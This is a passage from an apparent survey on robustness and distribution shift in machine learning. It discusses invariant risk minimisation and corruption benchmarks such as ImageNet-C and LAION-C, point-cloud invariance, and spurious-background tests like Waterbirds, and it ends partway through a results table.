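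The theorems assume that the agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that matter to its utility, which is true of classifying a photograph but not of most driving. They also assume that no single policy is best in every environment, because an agent following such a policy could succeed without knowing anything about its environment. Finally, they exclude finely tuned cases in which a variable influences the utility but never its expected value.

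The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its policies contain the same information as one. The network need not store anything that looks like a diagram. The theorem concerns what an agent knows about causes, not which features it relies on, so the agent can still use shortcuts. An agent with zero regret will use the background wherever it knows that the background is informative, and stop using it elsewhere.

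Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026). *General agents contain world models* (2025) concerns agents that generalise to new goals in a fixed environment. Such an agent must have learned how its actions change the state of the environment, but it need not have learned some of the causal relations that generalising to new environments would require.

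Yamin and colleagues themselves studied agents that do not know which environment they are in. Suppose that two environments require different actions in a state that looks the same in both. They proved that the agent's memory on reaching that state must then differ between the two. The total variation distance between the two distributions of memory, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, is at least

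1 − η₁ − η₂.

Each η is the agent's maximum shortfall from the best possible value, divided by the smallest loss from a wrong action in that state. This loss is adjusted for the chance of reaching the state and for the discounting of later rewards. If both η values are 0.1, the distance is at least 0.8. Therefore, if a system has to drive more slowly in fog and must remember earlier observations to know that there is fog, its memory cannot be invariant to fog.

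### What robustness to weather leaves open

Richens and Everitt's theorems assume good performance under interventions on every variable in the environment, including the background. If an intervention puts tarmac in every picture, the background classifier answers "car" every time and is right only half of the time, which is far below what the theorems require.

Robustness to weather covers interventions on a single variable. The background classifier is 95% accurate in all weathers, so its regret is at most five percentage points in any mixture of them. That is a fairly tight bound for this smaller family of shifts. But because the classifier's policy is the same in all of them, an observer who varied the weather would find no switching points, and so could infer nothing about cars, backgrounds or the link between them.

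Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still requires causal knowledge, but less of it. Their proof suggests that this knowledge concerns the variables whose changes alter the best decision. In the fog calculation, for example, the best weight to give the car's appearance relative to the background depends on the weather. An agent that always weighted the two correctly would have to contain information about how fog affects the visibility of cars.

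The theorems also limit what training can achieve. Suppose the training data are labelled examples from a single distribution, p(x, y). An algorithm that guaranteed low regret under shifts in both inputs and labels would have to determine whether the labels cause the inputs or the inputs cause the labels. In general, it can't do this from p(x, y) without further assumptions. Developers who want such a guarantee need data from more than one environment, or some other source of causal knowledge.

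### Looking for causes by comparing environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to learn from data collected in several environments. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture and 90% in another, while most camels stand in deserts. Ordinary training pools the pictures, so the network may learn to recognise pasture. Pooling also discards useful evidence that the link between cows and their shape is stable across countries while the link between cows and pasture varies.

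*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) searches for features with a stable link to the label. Let Φ compute a representation of the input, let w turn this representation into a prediction, and let R_e be the risk in environment e. The objective is to

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summing over the training environments,

subject to the condition that w is the best possible predictor from Φ in every one of them. For the usual losses, this means that a given value of Φ implies the same expected label in every environment where it occurs. The requirement differs from the invariance of the previous sections, because the model's output may change when a nuisance changes, as long as the output keeps its meaning.

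Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a quantity Y that has a cause X₁ and an effect X₂. X₁ has variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Y equals X₁ plus noise of the same variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear predictions of Y are as follows.

| Prediction from | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
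| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Ordinary training relies mostly on X₂, because X₂ predicts Y better in these environments. But if something other than Y came to determine X₂, the trained model's error could grow without limit. Only a model that uses X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments, so the condition selects X₁, the cause of Y.

The full problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues used a simplified version. It multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty if some other value of w would reduce the loss in any environment:

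Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

They tested it on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule that ignored colour could exceed 75% accuracy. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in the test |
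| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The method succeeded here because the link between colour and label varied between the training environments. If a developer used kinds of weather as the environments for the road pictures at the start of this section, the background would satisfy IRM's condition, because a picture with tarmac has a 95% chance of showing a car in every kind of weather.

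### Too few environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that with enough varied training environments, a linear representation that satisfies the invariance condition in those environments also satisfies it in all others. If the input has d dimensions and the representation has r, the proof requires more than d − r + d/r environments, which is more than 100 when d = 100 and r = 10. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, and they hoped the theory could be improved to match.

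Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold. In their model, each picture has core features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d_e environmental features, whose average values depend on the environment. If the input is a linear function of all these features, IRM finds the best predictor that uses core features alone when there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, the lowest-risk solution uses environmental features, provided that the environments' averages are linearly independent.

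This example shows how IRM's condition can fail to exclude two cues, grass and fences. The table gives each cue's average for pictures of cows in each environment. The average for pictures of camels is minus that number, and a cue's value in any picture is the average plus standard normal noise.

| Environment | Grass cue | Fence cue | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First training country | 2 | 1 | 3 |
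| Second training country | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New country | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each cue on its own has a different relation to the label in the two training countries, but the sum of the cues has the same relation in both. A predictor that uses only this sum satisfies IRM's condition and is right 98.3% of the time in training. If a predictor based on the animals' shape is right 97.7% of the time, the one based on grass and fences looks better, but it is right only 1.7% of the time in the new country. A third training country in which both cues averaged 0.5 would have ruled out this predictor, because the sum would average only 1 there.

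Real photographs may contain thousands of background features, so developers will rarely have more environments than features. If the input is a nonlinear function of the features, even a large number of environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only core features when the environmental features look like those in training, and uses all features otherwise. With 100 environmental features, one version differs from the ideal predictor on fewer than four training inputs in a million, so the difference hardly affects the penalty. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained predictor. If the new environment also reverses the cues strongly enough, nearly all its answers are wrong.

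This proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would produce it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments did cover all the possibilities, ordinary training should work about as well.

### A flaw in the simplified method

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate problem that arises in a model with only two yes-or-no features. It reduces the coloured digits to a label Y = ±1, a "shape" that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a "colour" that agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test environment, the correlation between colour and label is reversed, and they agree only 10% of the time. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

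| Method | Training loss, first environment | Training loss, second environment | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM ignores the colour, as Arjovsky and colleagues intended, but the simplified method relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. It predicts 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate +1, and 0.29 when only the shape does.

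The simplified penalty measures only whether multiplying all of a model's outputs by one number would reduce its error. When the model outputs 0.96, the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second, so the prediction is too high. When it outputs 0.29, the average label is 0.38 and 0.50, so the prediction is too low. With a single multiplier, these errors cancel, and the penalty is zero even though the same output corresponds to different average labels in the two environments. Kamath and colleagues proved that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments.

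In this example, the failure harms the model's confidence but not its accuracy. All three models choose the same sign as the shape, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. Kamath and colleagues point out that a truly invariant predictor can also have different losses in different environments. Because IRM minimises the loss over the training environments, it may therefore select an invariant predictor that does worse in other environments.

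### Which shortcuts a penalty can remove

Many later methods also penalise differences between environments. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) explains why these methods behave differently by expanding each objective for small weights on the shortcut. Penalties with a term quadratic in the model's parameters, such as those that match average features across environments, can remove a shortcut completely at a finite strength. If the leading term is quartic (fourth-order), as in some methods that match the features' covariances, the penalty shrinks the shortcut but never removes it completely.

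In their simplest model, the final weight on a feature is

max(|a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂g)), 0) / (m + λ₄g).

Here, a measures how well the feature predicts the label, and g measures how much its relation to the label varies between environments. The quadratic and quartic penalties have strengths λ₂ and λ₄, ordinary weight decay has strength μ, and m depends on the loss. The table uses invented values with μ = 0.1 and m = 1.

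| Penalty | Core feature (a = 0.6, g = 0.1) | Shortcut that varies (a = 0.8, g = 1) | Shortcut that does not vary in training (a = 0.8, g = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic, λ₂ = 10 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Quartic, λ₄ = 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

With the quadratic penalty, any strength between 6.3 and 35 removes the varying shortcut and keeps the core feature. Neither penalty affects a shortcut whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. The background cue at the start of this section is such a shortcut if the environments differ only in weather.

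Wang and colleagues confirmed these patterns in small networks, including one for handwritten digits. They also note that, without added assumptions about the causes, data from finitely many environments do not determine how sensitive each combination of features is to the environment.

### How many domains are enough

No number of training domains (also called environments) is enough without an assumption about how they relate to the new one. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) point out in *Rural Readiness* that if all the observed domains are identical and the new one differs markedly from them, data from a thousand domains are no more informative than data from one. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool developed at large research hospitals and then used in rural clinics.

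They therefore ask for something weaker. Consider all the rules in some family that have an error of at most β in every observed domain. The data give no reason to prefer one of these rules to another in an unseen domain, so the learner only has to do about as well there as the worst of them.

For the road pictures, suppose β is 5% and the domains are kinds of weather. The background classifier meets this limit in every kind of weather. If the agreement between background and label reverses in a new domain, the classifier's error is 95%, so the guarantee for new domains must allow an error of at least 95%. The guarantee becomes useful only if the link between background and label changes enough in some observed domain to rule out the background classifier.

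Dwork and colleagues also calculated how many labelled examples the weaker goal requires. Let k be the number of observed domains, d the VC dimension of the family (a measure of its flexibility), α < β an error that some rule in the family achieves in every observed domain, and δ the permitted chance of failure. In the worst case, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number is

β/(β − α)² · k(d + log(1/δ)).

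If the comparison also includes rules that fail in a fraction φ of the domains, 1/φ replaces k. With 10,000 domains and φ = 1%, this reduces the number of examples about a hundredfold.

The saving is in the number of examples, not the number of domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao showed in 2025 that if domains are random draws from a larger population, the number of domains needed grows with the domain shattering dimension, a quantity that depends on the family of rules. A few labelled examples from the new domain do not help in the worst case either. Dwork and colleagues proved that the requirement for examples from the old domains remains until the new domain supplies nearly enough examples to train a model on its own.

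### When the data leave the choice open

If several rules fit all the available domains, the inductive bias of the training method determines which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test set. These models may still differ under stress tests, which change the inputs in some chosen way. Even the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, can determine which model the procedure produces.

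A recent example comes from test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to new conditions using unlabelled pictures. Many such methods make predictions more confident by reducing their *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of one of these methods on heavily blurred pictures, differing only in the random seed. The final entropies were almost equal, between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy.

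This case differs slightly from D'Amour and colleagues' definition, because the five runs agreed on entropy and not on ordinary test accuracy. Shamsi and colleagues also did not establish which features each run relied on. But the experiment does show how little we can learn about a model from a matching score. When the method adapted to one picture at a time, accuracy rose by two to three percentage points if it adapted several copies at once, kept them different and combined their predictions.

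Inductive bias could favour either core or spurious features, but Arjovsky and colleagues saw reasons to expect it to favour spurious ones. When a network has many more parameters than it needs, training tends to find a simple solution, and a large patch of green is simpler to detect than the shape of a cow.

Passing a fog test can raise or lower the probability that a network relies on the right feature, depending on this bias and on how fog affects each feature. Suppose that 80% of the networks from some training procedure rely on the car, which is the right feature, and 20% rely on the background. If fog hides cars more than backgrounds, perhaps 25% of the first group and all of the second pass the test. The probability that a network relies on the car then falls from 80% to 50% if it passes. If fog instead hides backgrounds more, so that 80% of the first group and 10% of the second pass,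 the probability rises to 97%.

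## Does robustness to one perturbation carry over to others?

In most experiments, training a model on one perturbation usually helps with others that look similar and does little for the rest. So if a car detector works in rain, snow and darkness, but its developers have no pictures of fog, they can't safely assume that it has learned what a car looks like and will work in fog too. There are exceptions to this pattern, and for models trained on much of the web it is hard to know which perturbations are new.

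### From one kind of noise to another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained one type of convolutional network to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as cars, dogs and chairs. They trained it many times, each time on pictures with a different distortion. Each network beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

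Two of the distortions were kinds of noise that look very similar to people. *Salt-and-pepper noise* turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, while *uniform noise* changes every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. A network trained on either kind did little better than guessing on the other.

Training on a wider variety of distortions barely helped networks handle a new one. Two more networks each trained on eight distortions, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both did well on all eight, so a single network can learn to handle many distortions. But they scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of their training, while a network that trained on that noise scored above 70%.

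Geirhos and colleagues also compared people with three networks trained only on ordinary photographs. People were more robust than the networks to ten of the twelve distortions. People don't encounter most of these exact distortions in daily life, so broad robustness must be possible in principle.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C so that researchers could compare networks on the same set of distortions. It applies 15 types of corruption to test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures:

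- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital effects: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph. Software generates all of them, so a model that copes with the simulated fog may not cope with real fog.

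The score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the *corruption error* is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), summing over the five severities.

The average over the 15 types is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7% overall and 66% on fog.

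A network with a lower mCE doesn't necessarily lose less accuracy when images are corrupted. ResNet-50 also made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error to 70% and ResNet-50's to 53.7%, giving ResNet-50 a corruption error of 76.7%. AlexNet's error has risen by 26.5 points and ResNet-50's by 29.8, so ResNet-50 has lost more accuracy despite its lower error. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second score from such increases, and by that score ResNet-50 was less robust than AlexNet.

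*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* discourages researchers from training on its 15 corruption types, so that the benchmark measures performance on novel corruptions, but it allows training on other distortions. This rule assumes that a corruption is new to a network if the training data included no corruption of that name.

### How close training comes to the test

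Mintun, Kirillov and Xie showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that this assumption is too generous. They trained networks with *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, and tested them on pictures with motion blur. Although none of the alterations was motion blur, shifting, shearing or rotating the pictures reduced errors, while changing their colours did not. The method sometimes laid several altered copies on top of one another, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks like a blur.

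Mintun and colleagues then measured the resemblance. They took a network that had trained without any of the alterations under study, and used its last hidden layer to turn each picture x into a list of numbers g(x). They represented a transformation t by the average change it makes to these numbers:

f(t) = mean of [g(t(x)) − g(x)], over a fixed sample of pictures.

Two transformations are close if they change the numbers in the same way, even if their algorithms have nothing in common. The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation method and a corruption is

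MSD = min ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖, over a large sample of augmentations a,

where the mean is over random versions c of the corruption. For a small example with two numbers per transformation, let the corruption be at (0, 3) and three sampled augmentations at (0.5, 2.8), (4, 0) and (3, −1). The nearest augmentation is 0.54 away, so that is the MSD. The average of the three is at (2.5, 0.6), which is 3.47 away.

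The nearest sample matters more than the average because networks learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which is like a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. The networks' error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks tended to make fewer errors on corruptions closer to the alterations they were trained on. The distance measure worked poorly for brightness, and it did not predict the error on fog of networks trained with AutoAugment, a popular augmentation method.

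If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike any in ImageNet-C. To test this, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and several unusual kinds of noise. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training did about as badly on these ten as on ImageNet-C.

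| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of photo edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (blends of simple edits) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (which also alters a deep representation of the picture) | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

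Patch Gaussian, the narrowest method, lost nearly all of its advantage. The others kept more than half of theirs, perhaps because a broad mix of alterations is more likely to contain something close to a new corruption. (The network in the last row came from other researchers and had different training settings, so its gains are only approximate.)

Some of the remaining gains are doubtful too. One of the new corruptions is conceptually similar to impulse noise, although the measure put the two far apart. Every method did much better on this corruption than ordinary training did. Without it and the checkerboard, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

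The new corruptions were not simply harder than those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues tested five strong networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation, and the networks' error rates on the new benchmark ranged from 3.4 points lower than on ImageNet-C to 1.1 points higher.

### Milder and stronger versions

Robustness may not even carry over to a slightly stronger version of the same perturbation. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) describes tests on handwritten digits with ten levels of noise. The researchers used more than 20 methods to train networks on the milder levels. The networks that did best at one mild level lost more than 10% of their accuracy at a slightly noisier level. Larger networks narrowed the differences but didn't remove them.

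Whether training on strong perturbations prepares a network for mild ones depends on the perturbation. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also coped with the noise levels in between. But training on upright and strongly rotated digits sometimes made a network worse at slight rotations than training on upright digits alone. When photographs were made both darker and noisier, training on moderate examples protected against milder ones, but training on the most extreme examples reduced accuracy even on clean photographs. A developer who trains a network on pictures of dense fog therefore can't assume that it will handle light haze.

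### Ten networks for point clouds

The most systematic recent evidence comes from *point clouds*, the sets of points in space that laser scanners and depth cameras produce. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027) compared ten architectures on objects from five sources. Two were collections of computer-designed objects, and the other three were scans of products, indoor scenes and buildings.

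Five of the architectures were standard. Another three were *rotation-invariant*, meaning they use only quantities that stay the same when an object turns. The other two were *equivariant*, meaning their internal features turn with the object in a known way. This also lets them produce an output that doesn't depend on the object's orientation.

Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much each network's representation of an object changed under rotation, noise and occlusion (hiding part of the surface). Their measure, *drift*, is how much cosine similarity falls as the perturbation increases from a reference strength to the most severe. When designed objects turned about the vertical axis, drift was 0.259 for PointNet, a standard network, and practically zero for two of the rotation-invariant networks.

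Under noise, the order reversed. RIConv++, which had almost no drift under rotation, had the highest drift of all ten networks at 0.537, while PointNet's was 0.143. The rotation-invariant networks were among the most fragile to noise in four of the five sources. These networks describe each point relative to axes calculated from its surroundings, and noise disturbs those axes. So a network can be guaranteed invariant to one perturbation and still be unusually fragile to another.

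Chowdhury and colleagues then asked whether training could provide the missing robustness. They retrained all ten architectures with an added *invariance loss*:

L = classification loss + λ · Σ [1 − cos(z(x), z(T(x)))].

Here z(x) is the network's representation of object x, λ is 0.5, and the sum runs over three alterations T: a random rotation, random noise and occlusion. The extra term is zero when all three leave the direction of the representation unchanged.

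They tested the resulting models on ModelNet40-C, other researchers' benchmark of 15 corruption types at five severities. As a control, they trained every architecture on the altered objects without the invariance loss. The table gives averages over the ten architectures, with changes in percentage points.

| Corruption | Accuracy before | Change with the invariance loss | Change with altered objects only |
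| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Similar to a training alteration* | | | |
| Surface missing, as in a laser scan | 36.4% | +13.4 | +17.0 |
| Occlusion | 43.4% | +10.5 | +12.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.3% | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Small parts cut out | 88.1% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Rotation | 82.0% | −1.3 | −5.4 |
| *Not similar, according to the researchers* | | | |
| Background points added | 29.9% | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Impulse noise | 69.6% | +5.8 | +4.3 |
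| Upsampling | 75.3% | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Uniform noise | 76.6% | +1.2 | −1.7 |
| Changes in point density (two types) | 86.6% and 89.0% | −0.1 and −0.3 | −0.6 and 0.0 |
| Shear and other distortions (four types) | 79% | −0.7 to −1.1 | −5.5 to −5.8 |

All ten architectures improved on the first two corruptions, which remove part of the surface, as the occlusion in training did. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a corruption improves only if the corruption resembles a training alteration and the network did badly on it before. Gaussian noise and small cut-outs resembled training alterations, but the networks already handled them well. The networks had the most room to improve on added background points, but nothing in training resembled them.

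The control shows that the gains came from the altered objects, not from the invariance loss. The loss instead limited the damage elsewhere, since accuracy on rotation, shear and the other distortions fell by more than five points without it.

Impulse noise may be an exception to the conclusion that gains never cross families, since the networks improved on it by 5.8 points although the researchers class it as untrained. But training included Gaussian noise, so the two could be placed in the same family, and only six of the ten architectures improved on impulse noise. The conclusion also depends heavily on background points, the only untrained corruption on which the networks had been failing badly. The shear and distortion results do support it, because error rates there were about 21% and training did not reduce them.

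The fragility of rotation-invariant networks to noise turned out to be partly a matter of training. After training with the invariance loss, RIConv++ and PointMLP, a standard network, both averaged 82.3% over all the corruptions. In each of three training runs, the best standard network and the best rotation-invariant one finished within 2.5 points of each other. (These tests used only ten classes of designed objects.)

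Training a network to be invariant to rotation can lower its accuracy on unaltered objects and under noise. When Chowdhury and colleagues widened the range of rotations in training, the accuracy of DGCNN, another standard network, fell from 95.0% to 84.7% on unaltered objects and from 87.3% to 72.0% under the strongest noise. Its accuracy became nearly the same at every angle, but was lower than that of RIConv++.

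### From common classes to rare ones

A network that is robust to a perturbation on one class of object may not be robust to it on another, even though fog, lighting and background affect many classes in much the same way. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found that invariance transfers poorly between classes, and that networks were much less invariant on classes with few examples even when the training method compensated for the imbalance. For example, a network could learn to ignore fog from thousands of images of cars but still misclassify horse-drawn carts in fog if its training data contained only a few carts. A fog test that consists mostly of cars may not reveal this.

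Zhou and colleagues got better results with a generative model that learned the nuisance transformations themselves. A network that learns what a perturbation does may be able to apply what it learned where it has no examples.

### Learning the transformation itself

Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, used a similar idea to handle rotations missing from the training data. They placed handwritten digits on random checkerboards and rotated them in steps of 36 degrees. They trained on rotations of up to 72 degrees either way and tested on the full circle. An ordinary small network scored 74% to 79% on the angles from training but 25% to 32% on the others.

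Their method turns each picture into 70 numbers and learns an *operator* φ, a matrix that represents one step of rotation. If a digit has turned by k steps, applying the inverse of φ k times should recover the numbers for the upright digit. In training, the network receives two rotated versions of the same digit and undoes both rotations, and a penalty applies if the results differ. Another penalty, ‖φᴺ − I‖, pushes φ toward a matrix that leaves the numbers unchanged when applied N times.

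The method can extend beyond the training range because a turn of 144 degrees is four steps of 36. When the angle is unknown, the method tries every number of steps and picks the one whose result is closest to a stored set of examples. With a learned operator, accuracy was 85% to 89% at every angle. When the researchers supplied the angle, it was at least 95%.

A version of the method trained separately on horizontal and vertical shifts also stayed accurate on most diagonal shifts, which combine the two, though in that test it was given the size of each shift.

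These are simple digits, and Dinh and Deny point out that nobody has yet shown such methods to work outside the training range on large, complex datasets. Rotation is also unusually convenient, because reversing it loses almost nothing. Fog does build up in steps, since two layers of haze act like one thicker layer. But reversing it amplifies the noise along with the faint signal, and the earlier fog calculation showed that this doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

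Language models provide a different example of wider transfer. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) studied the internal representations of seven models, using 1,400 sentences and variants of them. Some variants kept the meaning and changed the style in one of eight ways, such as making the sentence formal, passive or verbose. Others changed the meaning, for example by adding a negation or replacing a name.

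Ahtesham and Zhong then fitted 256 directions in each model's representation space so that changes of meaning would move the representation along them and changes of style would not. Their score is the average squared movement along these directions when meaning changes, divided by the average when style changes. A score above 1 means that the directions respond more to meaning than to style.

To test transfer, they withheld two of the eight styles from the fitting. The score for the withheld styles was above 1 in all seven models, ranging from 1.13 to 3.32 for directions shared by all sentences. Questions and passive sentences often scored higher than the styles used in fitting. Simplified and verbose sentences scored only 60% to 69% as high as the styles used in fitting, perhaps because shortening or padding a sentence is more likely to change what it conveys.

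A score of 1.13 indicates only slight selectivity, and the experiment did not test whether the models' answers stayed the same. The withheld styles were also new only to the fitted directions, since the models had almost certainly already read huge numbers of questions and passive sentences.

### What a web-trained model has already seen

The same doubt applies to image models tested on ImageNet-C. A network trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs has to generalise to cope with heavy blur or fog. But many newer models were trained on web collections such as LAION, which contain hundreds of millions or billions of pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C effects and easily found pictures with similar effects. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to the test corruptions rather than an ability to handle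 new ones.

*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* reports that CLIP, an early web-trained model, adapted well to many new tasks. But when a perturbation was rare in its pretraining data, even a mild version could reduce its accuracy disproportionately compared with that of networks trained from scratch.

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that they considered too artificial to be common on the web, and applied each at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad classes. To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information, they further trained a large web-trained model on those exact distortions.

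| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Other pictures of similar colour replace small tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | Horizontal strips and colour channels shift | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical line segments replace the picture | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes cover the picture | 64.4% | 89.8% |
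| Stickers | Patches from other images cover parts of it | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightness alternates between the squares of a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The average rose from 57% to 88%, so familiarity with a distortion still made a large difference. But 57% is far above guessing, whereas the 2018 networks scored 11% to 14% on a type of noise missing from their training. The distortions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but robustness now seems to carry over further than it did in 2018.

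That reading holds only if the distortions are new to the model. Li and colleagues tested this with the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which fits a normal distribution to the features of each set of pictures and measures the distance between the two distributions. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. They also tested 58 vision models, whose scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C.

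Both results show that LAION-C is less like typical web pictures, but neither shows that such pictures are absent from the web. The FID between ImageNet-C and LAION is 40, even though LAION contains pictures with ImageNet-C's effects. The FID compares whole collections, and Mintun and colleagues found that a very small share of similar training pictures can be enough for a model to learn from. A few thousand photo mosaics among billions of pictures would hardly change the FID, but a model might learn from them. Searching the training data for the pictures most similar to LAION-C's would be a better test of exposure. LAION-C has also been public since 2025, so later web collections may include it, although Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it.

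For comparison, 19 people classified the distorted pictures in 11,400 laboratory trials, seeing each picture for up to 2.5 seconds. The best models did about as well as the best people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and much better on the other three distortions. People still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The comparison somewhat favours the models because it takes the best of 58 models but the best of only 19 people. Even so, people had been clearly ahead on most distortions in 2018.

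The models succeeded in a different way from people. Li and colleagues measured whether models and people made mistakes on the same pictures, using a scale on which 1 means identical mistakes and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The values ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues think the best models now combine many cues, probably including the background, so a distortion that spoils one cue no longer makes them fail.

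## What happens when a misleading cue is planted?

A network trained on pictures with a planted cue usually relies on that cue to some extent, even when the right feature is clearly visible. Because the researchers chose the cue, they know the wrong reason in advance and can test for it by breaking the cue's link with the label and counting the mistakes. These experiments provide the best evidence that systems that avoid shortcuts also tend to cope with other shifts, but some of the systems tested cope well with new conditions for the wrong reason.

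### Birds and dogs on the wrong backgrounds

Waterbirds, one of the most widely used tests of this kind, requires a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land, and in most of the training pictures the background matches the bird. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) give the numbers in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

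| Training pictures | On land | On water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background gets 95.0% of these pictures right, although it is wrong about every picture in two of the four groups. Average accuracy barely registers such failures. At these proportions, a network that misclassified a quarter of the waterbirds on land would lose only 0.3 percentage points. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*:

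WGA = min over g of the accuracy on group g,

where a group is one combination of label and background.

Roder and Schweighofer trained networks on all four groups, then on the two large groups alone. In the second case, the background matched the label in every training picture.

| Training method | Worst group (all groups in training) | Overall | Worst group (large groups only) | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
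| Ordinary | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
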